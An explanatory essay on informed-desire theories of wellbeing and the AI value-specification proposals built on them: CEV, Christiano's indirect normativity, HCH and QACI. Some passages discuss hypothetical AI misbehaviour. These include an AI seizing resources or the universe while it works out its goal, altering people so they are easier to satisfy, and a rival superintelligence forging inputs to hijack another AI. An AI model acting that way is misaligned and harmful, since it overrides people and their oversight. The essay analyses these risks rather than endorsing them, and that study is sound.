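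If the adviser lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the later ones would suffer from the first-kiss problem. In the more promising amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before living the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel thought this could fail in two ways. Suddenly remembering a monk's life while also remembering a gambler's may be so unlike living as the monk that the adviser can't judge the monk's life properly. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Requiring the adviser to stay sane may not help, because perhaps nobody similar enough to you to speak for you would come through it sane.

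The writer gwern, who outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that it requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that would defeat every moral theory. He imagines a utilitarian who finds a bomb that will destroy the planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, so the utilitarian may well choose wrongly, and nobody thinks this refutes utilitarianism. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern discusses, similarly argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, much like our rankings of ice cream flavours.

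This reply is convincing for small errors but less so for systematic ones, for example if every adviser underrates quiet lives because such lives are hard to remember vividly after exciting ones.

Another reply is that some lives can't be ranked against each other. A commenter on gwern's outline compares the question with baldness, where a good definition should leave it undecided whether some people are bald. If some equally well-informed versions of you recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither life is better for you.

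A benefactor with a budget might then choose whichever life takes fewer resources, but judging each change only against the previous step is not enough. Suppose your informed selves cannot rank a life by the sea that takes 6 units against a life in the city that takes 5, or the city life against a slightly worse life by the sea that takes 4. The benefactor could save a unit by moving you to the city, and later save another by moving you to the worse life by the sea. Each change is permissible, but you end up with a life that all your informed selves rank below the one you started with.

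Sobel also objected that a person has too many advisers. Your outlook changes over time, so an informed version of you at 30 may disagree with an informed version of you at 60. Choosing one version seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires comparing how strong their preferences are, which is as hard as doing so for two different people.

Muehlhauser and Williamson answer with a parliamentary model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates versions of you that start from different times and develop in different ways, then appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. If the 30-year-old cares most about travel and the 60-year-old about a garden, they might agree to some of each. Amnesia is unnecessary because no member has to live more than one life. But each member then has direct experience of only its own life and may misjudge the others. If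 most of the possible paths lead to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". The AI might also have obligations to the simulated versions. A commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable for comparing the wellbeing of one person's selves when people don't accept it as a final answer for comparing different people.

Muehlhauser and Williamson can tolerate some of these faults because they want to use the model only as a way for an AI to learn, accurately enough, what a person values. A definition of value, by contrast, must give a plausible answer in every case.

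### Whether a better self would judge fairly

Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who has known far better lives might decide that you would be better off dead. We might feel the same about our own lives after an accident that severely damaged our minds, simply because of how much we had lost. Such advice can be right for someone whose life is truly unbearable, but Sobel worries that the adviser would give it about a perfectly good life because that life compares so badly with the adviser's own.

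Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament doesn't clearly solve this problem, since its members may all have become much more capable than you. One commenter on their article argued that such an adviser would ask for you to be raised to its level rather than killed. That would be better advice, but raising people takes resources, and if there aren't enough to raise everyone, the adviser's opinion of people as they are still matters.

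Another commenter traced the problem to loss aversion. People typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100 and yours is worth 10. Compared with the adviser's life, yours is a loss of 90, which feels like a loss of at least 180. An adviser who started from nothing instead of from its own life would see yours as a gain of 10. Idealisation would remove the bias if it removed loss aversion. That is a reasonable assumption, because it is inconsistent to judge the same outcome differently from different starting points.

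### Whether the adviser is still you

gwern dismisses the worries about a mad or contemptuous adviser as anthropomorphism, since an ideal adviser need not share human weaknesses. However, the less the adviser resembles you, the less obvious it is that its preferences have anything to do with your good.

Connie Rosati made this the centre of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). She argued that your good must connect with what you care about, but your adviser may care about other things. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to fully understand how this hurts them, and the woman herself may lack it. The adviser may then want her to be gentler, but she may see no more reason to agree than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because some imaginary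 self is obsessed with it.

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness changes who you are, unlike choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream. To appreciate either life fully, you normally have to be a certain kind of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

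Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments affect only theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options. A theory could instead require only the information the person can take in. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This more modest adviser is easier to recognise as the same person, but it may share the person's blind spots. If the tactless woman can't imagine what it is like to be close to people, her adviser can't either, and it may never suggest something that would transform her life.

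Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. A timid man who admires courage already has a motive to become brave, and his adviser can appeal to it.

Sarch (2010) gives a more radical reply, rejecting Rosati's starting point that something can be good for you in itself only if you are capable of caring about it. He finds fault with all five of Rosati's arguments for that view. If he is right, the tactless woman's indifference is no objection to her adviser. But it is also harder to explain why her good should depend on any version of her preferences, because much of the appeal of preference theories comes from the idea that a person's good has to suit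 that person.

### Enoch's question

Even if an ideal adviser is possible and is still you, we can ask, as David Enoch did in "Why Idealize?" (2005), why its wants should have any authority. He was criticising a kind of subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because people want them.

Enoch compared idealising with checking the time. You replace the battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads, and a working watch is more likely to be right. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and you would have no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's information if their wants are evidence of a value that exists independently of those wants. Subjectivists deny that there is such a value, so they can't justify idealising this way. They also can't defend it merely by pointing out that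 it gives better answers, since many theories could be adjusted to do that, and Enoch wanted some other reason to choose this one.

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose that an AI use idealised preferences only as a method of discovery. Enoch's comparison supports this use, because the AI has an ordinary reason to improve its method. But something must then make the AI's conclusions right or wrong, and Muehlhauser and Williamson leave open what that is.

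Lewis defended idealising by arguing that it fits how people already justify their choices. When we doubt whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent value to discover. He conceded that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, keeping the practice of imagining things more fully but dropping the assumption behind it. Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, had offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

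Sobel answers that a badly informed desire is, in a sense, not for the thing you get. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available. Idealising gives people an accurate idea of each option, so that their desires respond to the options as they really are. The independent facts to be discovered are about what the options are like, not about which is best. Sobel compares this with a careful tasting of ice cream, in which the testers clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours without any view about which flavour ought to win.

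Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should prefer actual desires by default, because they want a person's good not to feel alien to that person. Sobel finds this argument weak. He replies that visitors to a town ask residents where to eat, and that it would be very strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because better information might give him alien desires. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

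Donald Hubin offers a way to correct mistakes without consulting a hypothetical self. He gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. Ben already wants to be healthy, so the benefactor needs the facts about clinics but no theory about what an ideal Ben would want. Pineapple is a harder case for Hubin. He can say that someone who has never tasted it already wants pleasant tastes, but it is less plausible that every good thing a person might discover satisfies a desire they already had.

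Sobel's answer seems the best available to a subjectivist, but it works only if a problem he raised earlier can be solved. If nobody can form an accurate idea of all the lives open to them, idealising can't provide the forecast that justifies it, as Sobel acknowledges. He called the approach unworkable in 1994, but by 2009 he considered informed desires the most plausible account of wellbeing, though he granted that serious criticisms remained.

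His answer also justifies only some kinds of idealising. Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how many different roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. Giving Ben an accurate idea of the clinic helps him want it for what it is. Making him calmer or more careful, as Harsanyi's definition does, may help him use that information, but it may also change what he wants for other reasons. Making him kinder would go further. Yudkowsky proposes acting on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and that proposal needs a justification beyond accuracy.

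## Coherent extrapolated volition and what people would want in common

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea of an ideal adviser from one person to all living humans and adds a rule for combining the results. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal of a superintelligent AI, which would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they would have in common. He meant it as an "initial dynamic", a starting process for finding out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a constitution or something else.

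Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, and argues that someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A hasn't really helped. Ben made the same kind of mistake about his sanatorium. Such cases need so little extrapolation that we just say Fred wants box B.

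Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different code. Today's Fred might not recognise the Fred who wrote it. But he already has wishes that bear on the question. Even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covers the solar system in them.

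### The four conditions

CEV is what we would wish for under four conditions. The first is that we *knew more*, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. The second is that we *thought faster*, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. In his example, you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, you would see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. In both examples, the person keeps the same goal and finds a better way to reach it.

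The third condition is that we were *more the people we wished we were*, and here the goal itself can change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

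Sobel's defence of idealising doesn't cover this change, because Fred may already have an accurate idea of what killing Steve would involve. Yudkowsky justifies it on the grounds that the standard comes from Fred himself. The AI extrapolates Fred's own judgement that compassion is better than hatred, rather than making that judgement for him. However, the same reasoning applies to a fanatic who is ashamed of his pity and wishes he were harder. His extrapolated volition would contain less pity, unless more knowledge or thought changed his ideal first.

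The fourth condition is that we *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people influence each other rather than extrapolate each person in isolation, partly for accuracy and partly because he expected some of that influence to make people nicer. The extrapolated people could decide that some influences, such as trash television, aren't worth including.

The method also depends on what people want. The AI has to ask whether Fred wants his hatred to count before it works out what he wants overall. It may also rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

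### Orange juice and better arguments

A later encyclopedia article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three main directions in which Yudkowsky extrapolates a single person, one of which is more knowledge. Suppose a friend asks you to bring her orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find lemonade and no orange juice. You use your idea of how she thinks to work out what she would request if she knew what was in the refrigerator. You conclude that she would ask for lemonade, so you bring her that. By the same reasoning, you would not bring her orange juice that you knew was poisoned, even though she asked for orange juice.

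Another direction is considering more arguments. You might want revenge on the Capulet family until someone explains what revenge does to civilisations in the long run. The remaining direction is reflectivity, which means knowing yourself better and, to some extent, having more self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may believe his motives are kind. If he saw how bitter he feels towards people who wear them, he might change his mind.

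More arguments improve a wish only if the arguments are good. LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition excludes anything that changes your mind by hacking your brain, such as a pattern of rotating spirals. It uses standards you would endorse yourself to distinguish valid arguments from hacks. This could easily become circular, because the AI can't work out what a wiser version of you would count as wisdom until it knows what "wiser" means. Yudkowsky's solution was to start with conditions that don't mention wisdom. The AI works out how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. It then works out how that slightly wiser person would define it, and tracks how far the extrapolation has moved from the present you.

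Even after extrapolating correctly, an AI could misuse the result. If its goal were to satisfy people's wishes, it could alter people until they were easy to satisfy. In a mailing-list message the following month, Yudkowsky (2004, *Collective Volition*) said that the AI should instead treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humanity would decide. If people wouldn't decide to have an AI alter them, the AI would have no reason to do it.

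### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defined three quantities that affect how much an AI should rely on an extrapolation, though he expected to replace them with something more elegant. One of them, *spread*, measures unpredictability. If events the AI cannot predict give you a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition is spread between wanting one and not wanting one.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, if you wouldn't want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, the AI can't please you either way.

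*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it, so the distance is short. Giving up the murder is a medium-distance volition, since he might need a long education before it seemed obvious. A long-distance volition is incomprehensible to your present self. For example, your distant future self might value cheesecake enormously for reasons you couldn't now understand.

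Yudkowsky thought that people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends already want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky held a powerful AI to a different standard. A genie that explains why a wish is deadly, then grants it because Fred angrily insists, hasn't helped him. But this standard makes Fred depend on the AI's accuracy where he can't check it, since he would need more education to understand a medium-distance extrapolation of his wishes.

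People can also contradict themselves in ways that no utility function can describe. Suppose a woman prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A utility function *u* would need *u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions), which is impossible. Behavioural economists have found circular preferences like this, for instance by choosing items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

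The Arbital article suggests several ways to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. You could give her whatever she would choose if offered all three at once. You could give her the one she would enjoy most, though if she is a vegetarian, it would not help to give her pepperoni because it would taste best to her. You could explain circular preferences to her and ask what she would like you to do about hers, unless her answer depends heavily on how you explain them. Or you could let her choose her own topping and only make sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza, since she clearly does not want to be poisoned.

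These methods may produce different answers. The difference hardly matters for a slice of pizza, but if she had circular preferences about a garden, a workshop and a library, the choice of method could determine how a large part of the budget is spent.

### Acting where wishes agree

Extrapolation gives the AI billions of separate volitions. It acts on them only as far as they *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly want the same thing, their wishes are clear and predictable, and there is no strong opposition. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would probably still disagree about them.

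The strength of a preference counts, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The result depends on the scale used to measure strength. If a minor preference counts as 1, the minority wins by 70 to 60 when a strong preference counts as 7, but loses by 60 to 50 when it counts as 5. Yudkowsky mentioned stronger emotions and more settled philosophy as signs of strength, but he gave no scale, and people's utility functions don't provide one.

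The Arbital article refers to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each member has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to them. This avoids comparing the strength of people's feelings directly. A minority that cares deeply about animals could protect them, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. But the parliament needs a disagreement point, and Yudkowsky agrees with a critic that the original choice, a randomly selected dictator, would give spiteful minorities far too much power.

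Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Within two days he changed his mind about where these rules belonged. If every change required a compromise, humanity might find it too hard to replace a bad starting process, including the compromise rule itself. He kept the rules mainly as a sketch of a world that would be nice to live in.

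Yudkowsky expected his four conditions to increase agreement, because some disputes depend on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hateful wishes cancel out, because two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while loving wishes add up, because people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, want compatible things. If extrapolated wishes still didn't cohere, he thought the AI should not force an answer. He would let it try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but accepted that humanity might not want anything in this sense.

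Requiring coherence also excludes some of the antisocial preferences that Harsanyi's rule would rule out. Dora's wish that Ben stay ill doesn't count if she wishes she were less envious. If she doesn't, Ben's strong wish to recover will probably block hers. But this protects Ben only if not too many people share Dora's wish.

Yudkowsky considered what would happen if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation. They might agree to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent beings. He refused to prevent this by adding a bill of rights, because that would impose his own morality on everyone, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested instead that someone might check the result, with the power to switch the AI off but not to change what it would do.

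The Arbital article proposes a more elaborate check, in which the AI tests the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the result fails, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power. If the new result also fails, the AI shuts down. This protects the victims if the contributors are decent people, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

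### When people want the same resource

The AI can leave pizza toppings alone because each person can choose their own. But Ana, Ben and Cleo all want to use the same 12 units of building materials, and even doing nothing affects who gets them, because they then go to whoever already controls them or gets to them first.

A reader's comment on the Arbital article makes a similar point about the whole world. If you were going to become dictator tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk, you could divide all resources equally among living humans or do nothing, but people could justifiably object to either. The commenter adds that many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives. These preferences almost always compete because satisfying any of them takes resources.

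The article discusses a small case of scarcity, in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. It recommends bringing a safe kind that they both like, if there is one. Otherwise, it recommends finding a kind that one likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who gets the kind they like. The article describes this as about as helpful as possible, and rejects the idea that imperfect agreement is a reason not to help at all.

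The coin flip is sensible, but it goes beyond what the two people agree on, since neither of them asked for it. It also gives someone who would love apple juice the same chance as someone who only slightly prefers orange, although coherence was supposed to take account of how strongly people want things. With the building materials, any two of the corrected projects fit within 12 units, so a fair lottery to decide who misses out could give each person a two-thirds chance of getting what they want.

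CEV could justify such a lottery if people's extrapolated selves agreed to it. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that where people disagree deeply about morality, the AI should look for shared "meta-principles" to fall back on. The Arbital article compares this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments are a good way to find out. It acknowledges that such agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows the answer.

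However, extrapolated people may know the answer, because they know everything the AI knows. Building the smallest projects first would use 9 units on Ben's clinic and Cleo's observatory, leaving only 3 of the 6 units Ana's garden needs. Ana would prefer the lottery, while Ben and Cleo would prefer building the smallest first. They will agree on a rule only if they care enough about fairness to accept one under which they may lose their own projects, or if the AI asks them to choose without knowing which project is theirs.

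Another option is to give each person a share and let them follow their own volition with it, somewhat like the separate worlds in Nozick's model. Yudkowsky thought this could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. A collective process can choose to hand decisions over to individuals, but a process that consults people only individually can't change the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right the first time. He also worried that an AI that followed only a six-month-old's volition might turn the infant into something very different from an adult, because a six-month-old has no wish to become one.

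Starting with a collective process avoids fixing those rules permanently, but the process still needs some rule for combining wishes before people can choose a better one. Yudkowsky recognised that programmers have to make that first choice, and that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final arrangements. For example, if the first rule gives strong feelings a lot of weight, people with strong feelings will have more say over whether to keep it.

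CEV would have less to divide if it did less. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave their futures to them. It might set a few background rules, such as an end to ageing, instead of arranging the details of everyone's life. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then have to divide most of their materials themselves, and the result would depend partly on who started with more bargaining power.

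### Whose wishes count

Programmers also have to choose the extrapolation base themselves, because the AI has nobody to consult until they do. Yudkowsky proposed including all humans alive when the AI starts, who could then decide whether to add chimpanzees.

The Arbital article argues for leaving out other mammals partly because we might be wrong to give them a say. If they should have one, our extrapolated selves will realise this and give it to them, but including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent. The article also warns that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

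The article acknowledges that the same arguments would allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only themselves, so it relies mainly on a political argument. Living people can support the project, oppose it or fight for control of it, and counting all of them is an obvious compromise. This argument doesn't cover animals or the dead, who can't take part in that dispute. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't either, but the article includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind.

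The commenter doubts that this compromise is so obvious. A rich person might want to weigh people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that they recommend counting all living humans because it is the default people can coordinate on, and that it may not be ideal.

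Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), argues that CEV should include any being, from farm animals to possible digital minds, that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. He asks us to imagine a version of CEV that extrapolates only men's volition. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but we would still reject the plan because they might not.

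Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human wishes already give other beings some influence, since the AI would also consider any beings that people would come to care about once their wishes were extrapolated. Moret answers that the men-only plan offers women the same indirect influence. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on it, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and have caused immense suffering on factory farms for the small benefit of taste. Digital minds could be at greater risk still, since they may be easy to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. He also points out that if keeping animals out of the base matters, that is presumably because including them would change what the AI does, in which case human wishes do not fully represent them.

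That is a strong answer to the claim that animals lose nothing by being left out. The worry about strange wishes is harder to dismiss. Moret argues that the victims' wishes would outweigh those of predators, because the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have. This makes a future full of suffering unlikely, but it is still unclear how much would be left for people. Humans would be a small minority of the base, so if each being counted equally, animals' wishes for habitat could easily outweigh people's wishes for gardens and observatories.

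Moret has a separate rule for minds that do not exist yet. If the AI served everyone it expected to exist after its next action, it would have a reason to create the easily pleased minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe. He would therefore have it serve only the beings that exist at the time, including new ones once they are created. The existing beings would know that anyone they create will have a say, so he expects them to choose carefully. This works if they decide together, but if each could create new minds independently, each would again have an incentive to create allies.

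He is not sure that anyone should try his version in practice. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge their suffering. A programming error might make it maximise the opposite of what they want. People who prefer ordinary CEV might resist, and their backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Whether to try CEV first

Yudkowsky treated CEV as provisional, and wrote in 2004 that he might abandon it the following year. The Arbital article recommends CEV only for a second advanced AI, built after one that carries out limited tasks. CEV would require an AI to act independently on an open-ended goal, and even phrases such as "know more" are hard to define precisely.

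His later statements are more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay updated in 2025 on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he says CEV is unworkable on the first try because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated. The main alternative is a *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down even though it doesn't want exactly what they want. He thinks this approach looks less unworkable than CEV, but still bad enough to kill everyone. In a 2023 note on Arbital, he added that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

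Yudkowsky and Soares still offer CEV as their answer to whose values a superintelligence should serve, if its creators ever become able to choose its goals. For now they want governments to halt development, and they consider debates about CEV a distraction. If Anyone Builds It warns that arguing about how to use a superintelligence makes it look like a prize, which could encourage countries to race to build one.

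## Letting a process of deliberation define what people want

CEV relies on a list of conditions, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and someone has to define each one. Some writers on AI instead describe a process of reflection so exactly that its output is a definite fact, like the result of a very long sum, and define "what people want" as that output. If Ana would ask for a walled garden after a century of thinking, then by this definition she wants a walled garden, and nobody has to decide beforehand which facts or virtues should lead her there.

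Letting deliberation define what people want is a form of *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Such a definition can be exact even if nobody can carry out the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about teaching ethics to AI, compares it with defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but mathematicians can estimate *n* closely. An AI with an indirect goal would likewise have to act on estimates.

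### A simulated person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2012) described what he believed was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without any restrictions and not obviously cause terrible results. He called this standard "not terrible", and did not consider the goal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

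The construction starts with detailed measurements of one person's brain. A mathematical model of the person, *H*, is defined as the best explanation of those measurements that an exhaustive search would find, roughly the simplest model that fits them. *H* then thinks for centuries in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. At the end, *H* writes down a utility function, *U*, and the AI's goal is to maximise *U*.

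*Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, notes that the process need only output a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. This makes the proposal more flexible, because the simulated person can make the number depend on what the AI does. For instance, the number could be high only if the AI replaces itself with a completely different kind of agent.

This assumes that the model stays faithful to the person for far longer than anyone has ever lived, and that the person stays sane and interested in the task. One commenter imagined someone kidnapping you and shutting you in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the commenter suggested, you might be mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make the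 environment extremely pleasant and create a community to work with, perhaps from simulations of other people.

That deals with loneliness, but it gives the person new ways to fail. Someone who first creates an attractive companion may never get back to work. Early decisions about the environment could change the person's character and so the final answer. The person also has to organise a society and stop its values from drifting, before there is anyone to help. Another commenter thought this far too hard for one person.

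The AI only has to reason about how the centuries of thought would probably end, without running them. If we can tell that *H* would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as we do can tell too, so it would avoid torturing people from the start.

A critic in *Formalizing value extrapolation* questioned whether the AI could always follow our reasoning. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain measurements and an instruction to search for the data that produced it. Nobody can practically recover the measurements from the hash. The definition still picks out the same *U*, and we still know that *U* condemns torture, because we know whose brain it was. But an AI with only the formula could learn nothing from it. One reply is that the AI could notice how well people predict each other and ask them. This seems right, but then the AI's good behaviour in the meantime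 depends on how well it understands people, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

An AI that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to gather resources, since more resources help with almost any goal. It might even need them to work out *U*, and commenters worried that it could use up the universe doing so. One participant answered that an AI capable of taking over the world to pursue *U* could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. But the danger is greatest while the AI still knows little about *U*. If it turned all 12 units of building materials into computers to learn how Ana, Ben and Cleo would want to divide them, there would be none left to divide by the time it had a perfect answer.

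### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Christiano later described a scheme in which nobody has to think for centuries. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the scheme HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In 2016 he thought it was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, although he saw many problems with it.

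Let *H*(*q*, *f*) be the answer Hugh gives to question *q* when he can consult a machine *f*. HCH is a machine that satisfies *f*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *f*) for every question. This equation may have more than one solution. If Hugh always passes the question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply, then *H*(*q*, *f*) = *f*(*q*) for any *f*, so every machine satisfies the equation and HCH's answers are left undefined. There is exactly one solution if Hugh only asks the machine smaller questions and answers the smallest ones himself.

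Suppose Hugh has to decide how Ana, Ben and Cleo should share their materials. He might ask one copy of himself what Ben would choose if Ben knew the facts. That copy could ask another whether mountain air cures diseased lungs, and a third how much material a clinic in the valley would need. Each copy answers whoever asked it, and Hugh combines the answers.

Small contributions can add up to a great deal of work. If each copy of a person thinks for a day and may consult ten copies on the next level, ten levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion, copies. Together they do about 3 million years of work, although no copy works for more than a day. One optimistic guess is that a tree of about this size could start with no knowledge of calculus and arrive at general relativity, but a sceptic pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

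The scheme assumes that people can break hard questions into pieces small enough for someone to answer in the time allowed. That is plausible for a mathematical proof, where one copy can use a result without knowing how another copy proved it, but less plausible for a question such as whether you would be happier as a monk. Sobel thought some lives can be evaluated only from experience, and a copy with one day can't get that experience or pass it on in a report.

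Hugh's copies could also mislead him. A peculiar solution to the equation might contain a "universal answer", a message so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it repeats it, whatever the question. A more cautious Hugh would resist such messages better, but he would also learn less from his copies.

Nobody can build an unlimited tree of people, so an AI would have to approximate one. It could first train a model, *P*₀, to predict what Hugh says when he works alone. It would then train *P*₁ to predict what he says when he can consult *P*₀, *P*₂ to predict what he says when he can consult *P*₁, and so on. At each stage the AI acts on the latest model's answers. This gives it definite instructions from the start, whereas an AI with Christiano's earlier goal has to guess how centuries of thought would end. But its early judgements about what Ana wants would be little better than Hugh's own, and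 it would persist in any mistakes that Hugh fails to notice.

### A week that could have gone differently

Leake bases her proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), on a real period in a real person's life. She presents it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series.

Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data and shows it to a user, who saves a file in reply about a week later. The random data contains no question, but the AI's goal refers to what the user *would* have replied if the file had contained one.

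The first question is how to score the AI's possible actions well. The user spends the week thinking and writes down some notes. These notes become the question in another counterfactual week, where the same user starts with no memory of writing them. The chain continues until the user marks a reply as final and gives a mathematical rule in it that scores every action between 0 and 1. A thousand weeks would provide about 19 years of thought by someone who never ages by more than a week. The user can also arrange for many weeks to run in parallel, so that the plan still works if a truck hits the user in one of them.

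The chain of weeks gives the instants in Leake's existential self-determination a way to deliberate. It defines what a person at one moment would conclude, without following one continuous life for decades.

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* defines the change of question mathematically. Let *ω* be the state of the world and *b* the random file in it. The definition uses pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. Program *f* separates the file from the rest of the world, *τ*, so that *f*(*ω*) = (*b*, *τ*). Program *g* puts the world back together with a different file of the same length, *b*′, which gives the counterfactual world *ω*′ = *g*(*b*′, *τ*). Pairs get more weight if they are simple, run quickly and produce a world whose past closely resembles the real world's. The definition then follows *ω*′ forward in time to the user's reply, which carries a long identifying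 code so that other data is unlikely to match it.

The random file has to be large because the definition searches every universe that a computer could generate, and a short file would occur in too many of them. Extra data, such as a copy of Wikipedia, helps identify our universe. The search may still find several matches, in which case the simplest version of the rule averages their scores.

Suppose the real user's week has 90% of the weight and scores action A at 0.8 and action B at 0.3. A false match has the other 10% and scores A at 0 and B at 1. Action A then averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and B averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, so the AI still prefers A. Leake hopes that accidental matches will add only weak noise like this. She worries more about deliberate ones, since another superintelligence might forge matching files to get control of the AI. Leake and Persson therefore consider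 replacing the average with a bargaining rule designed to resist threats.

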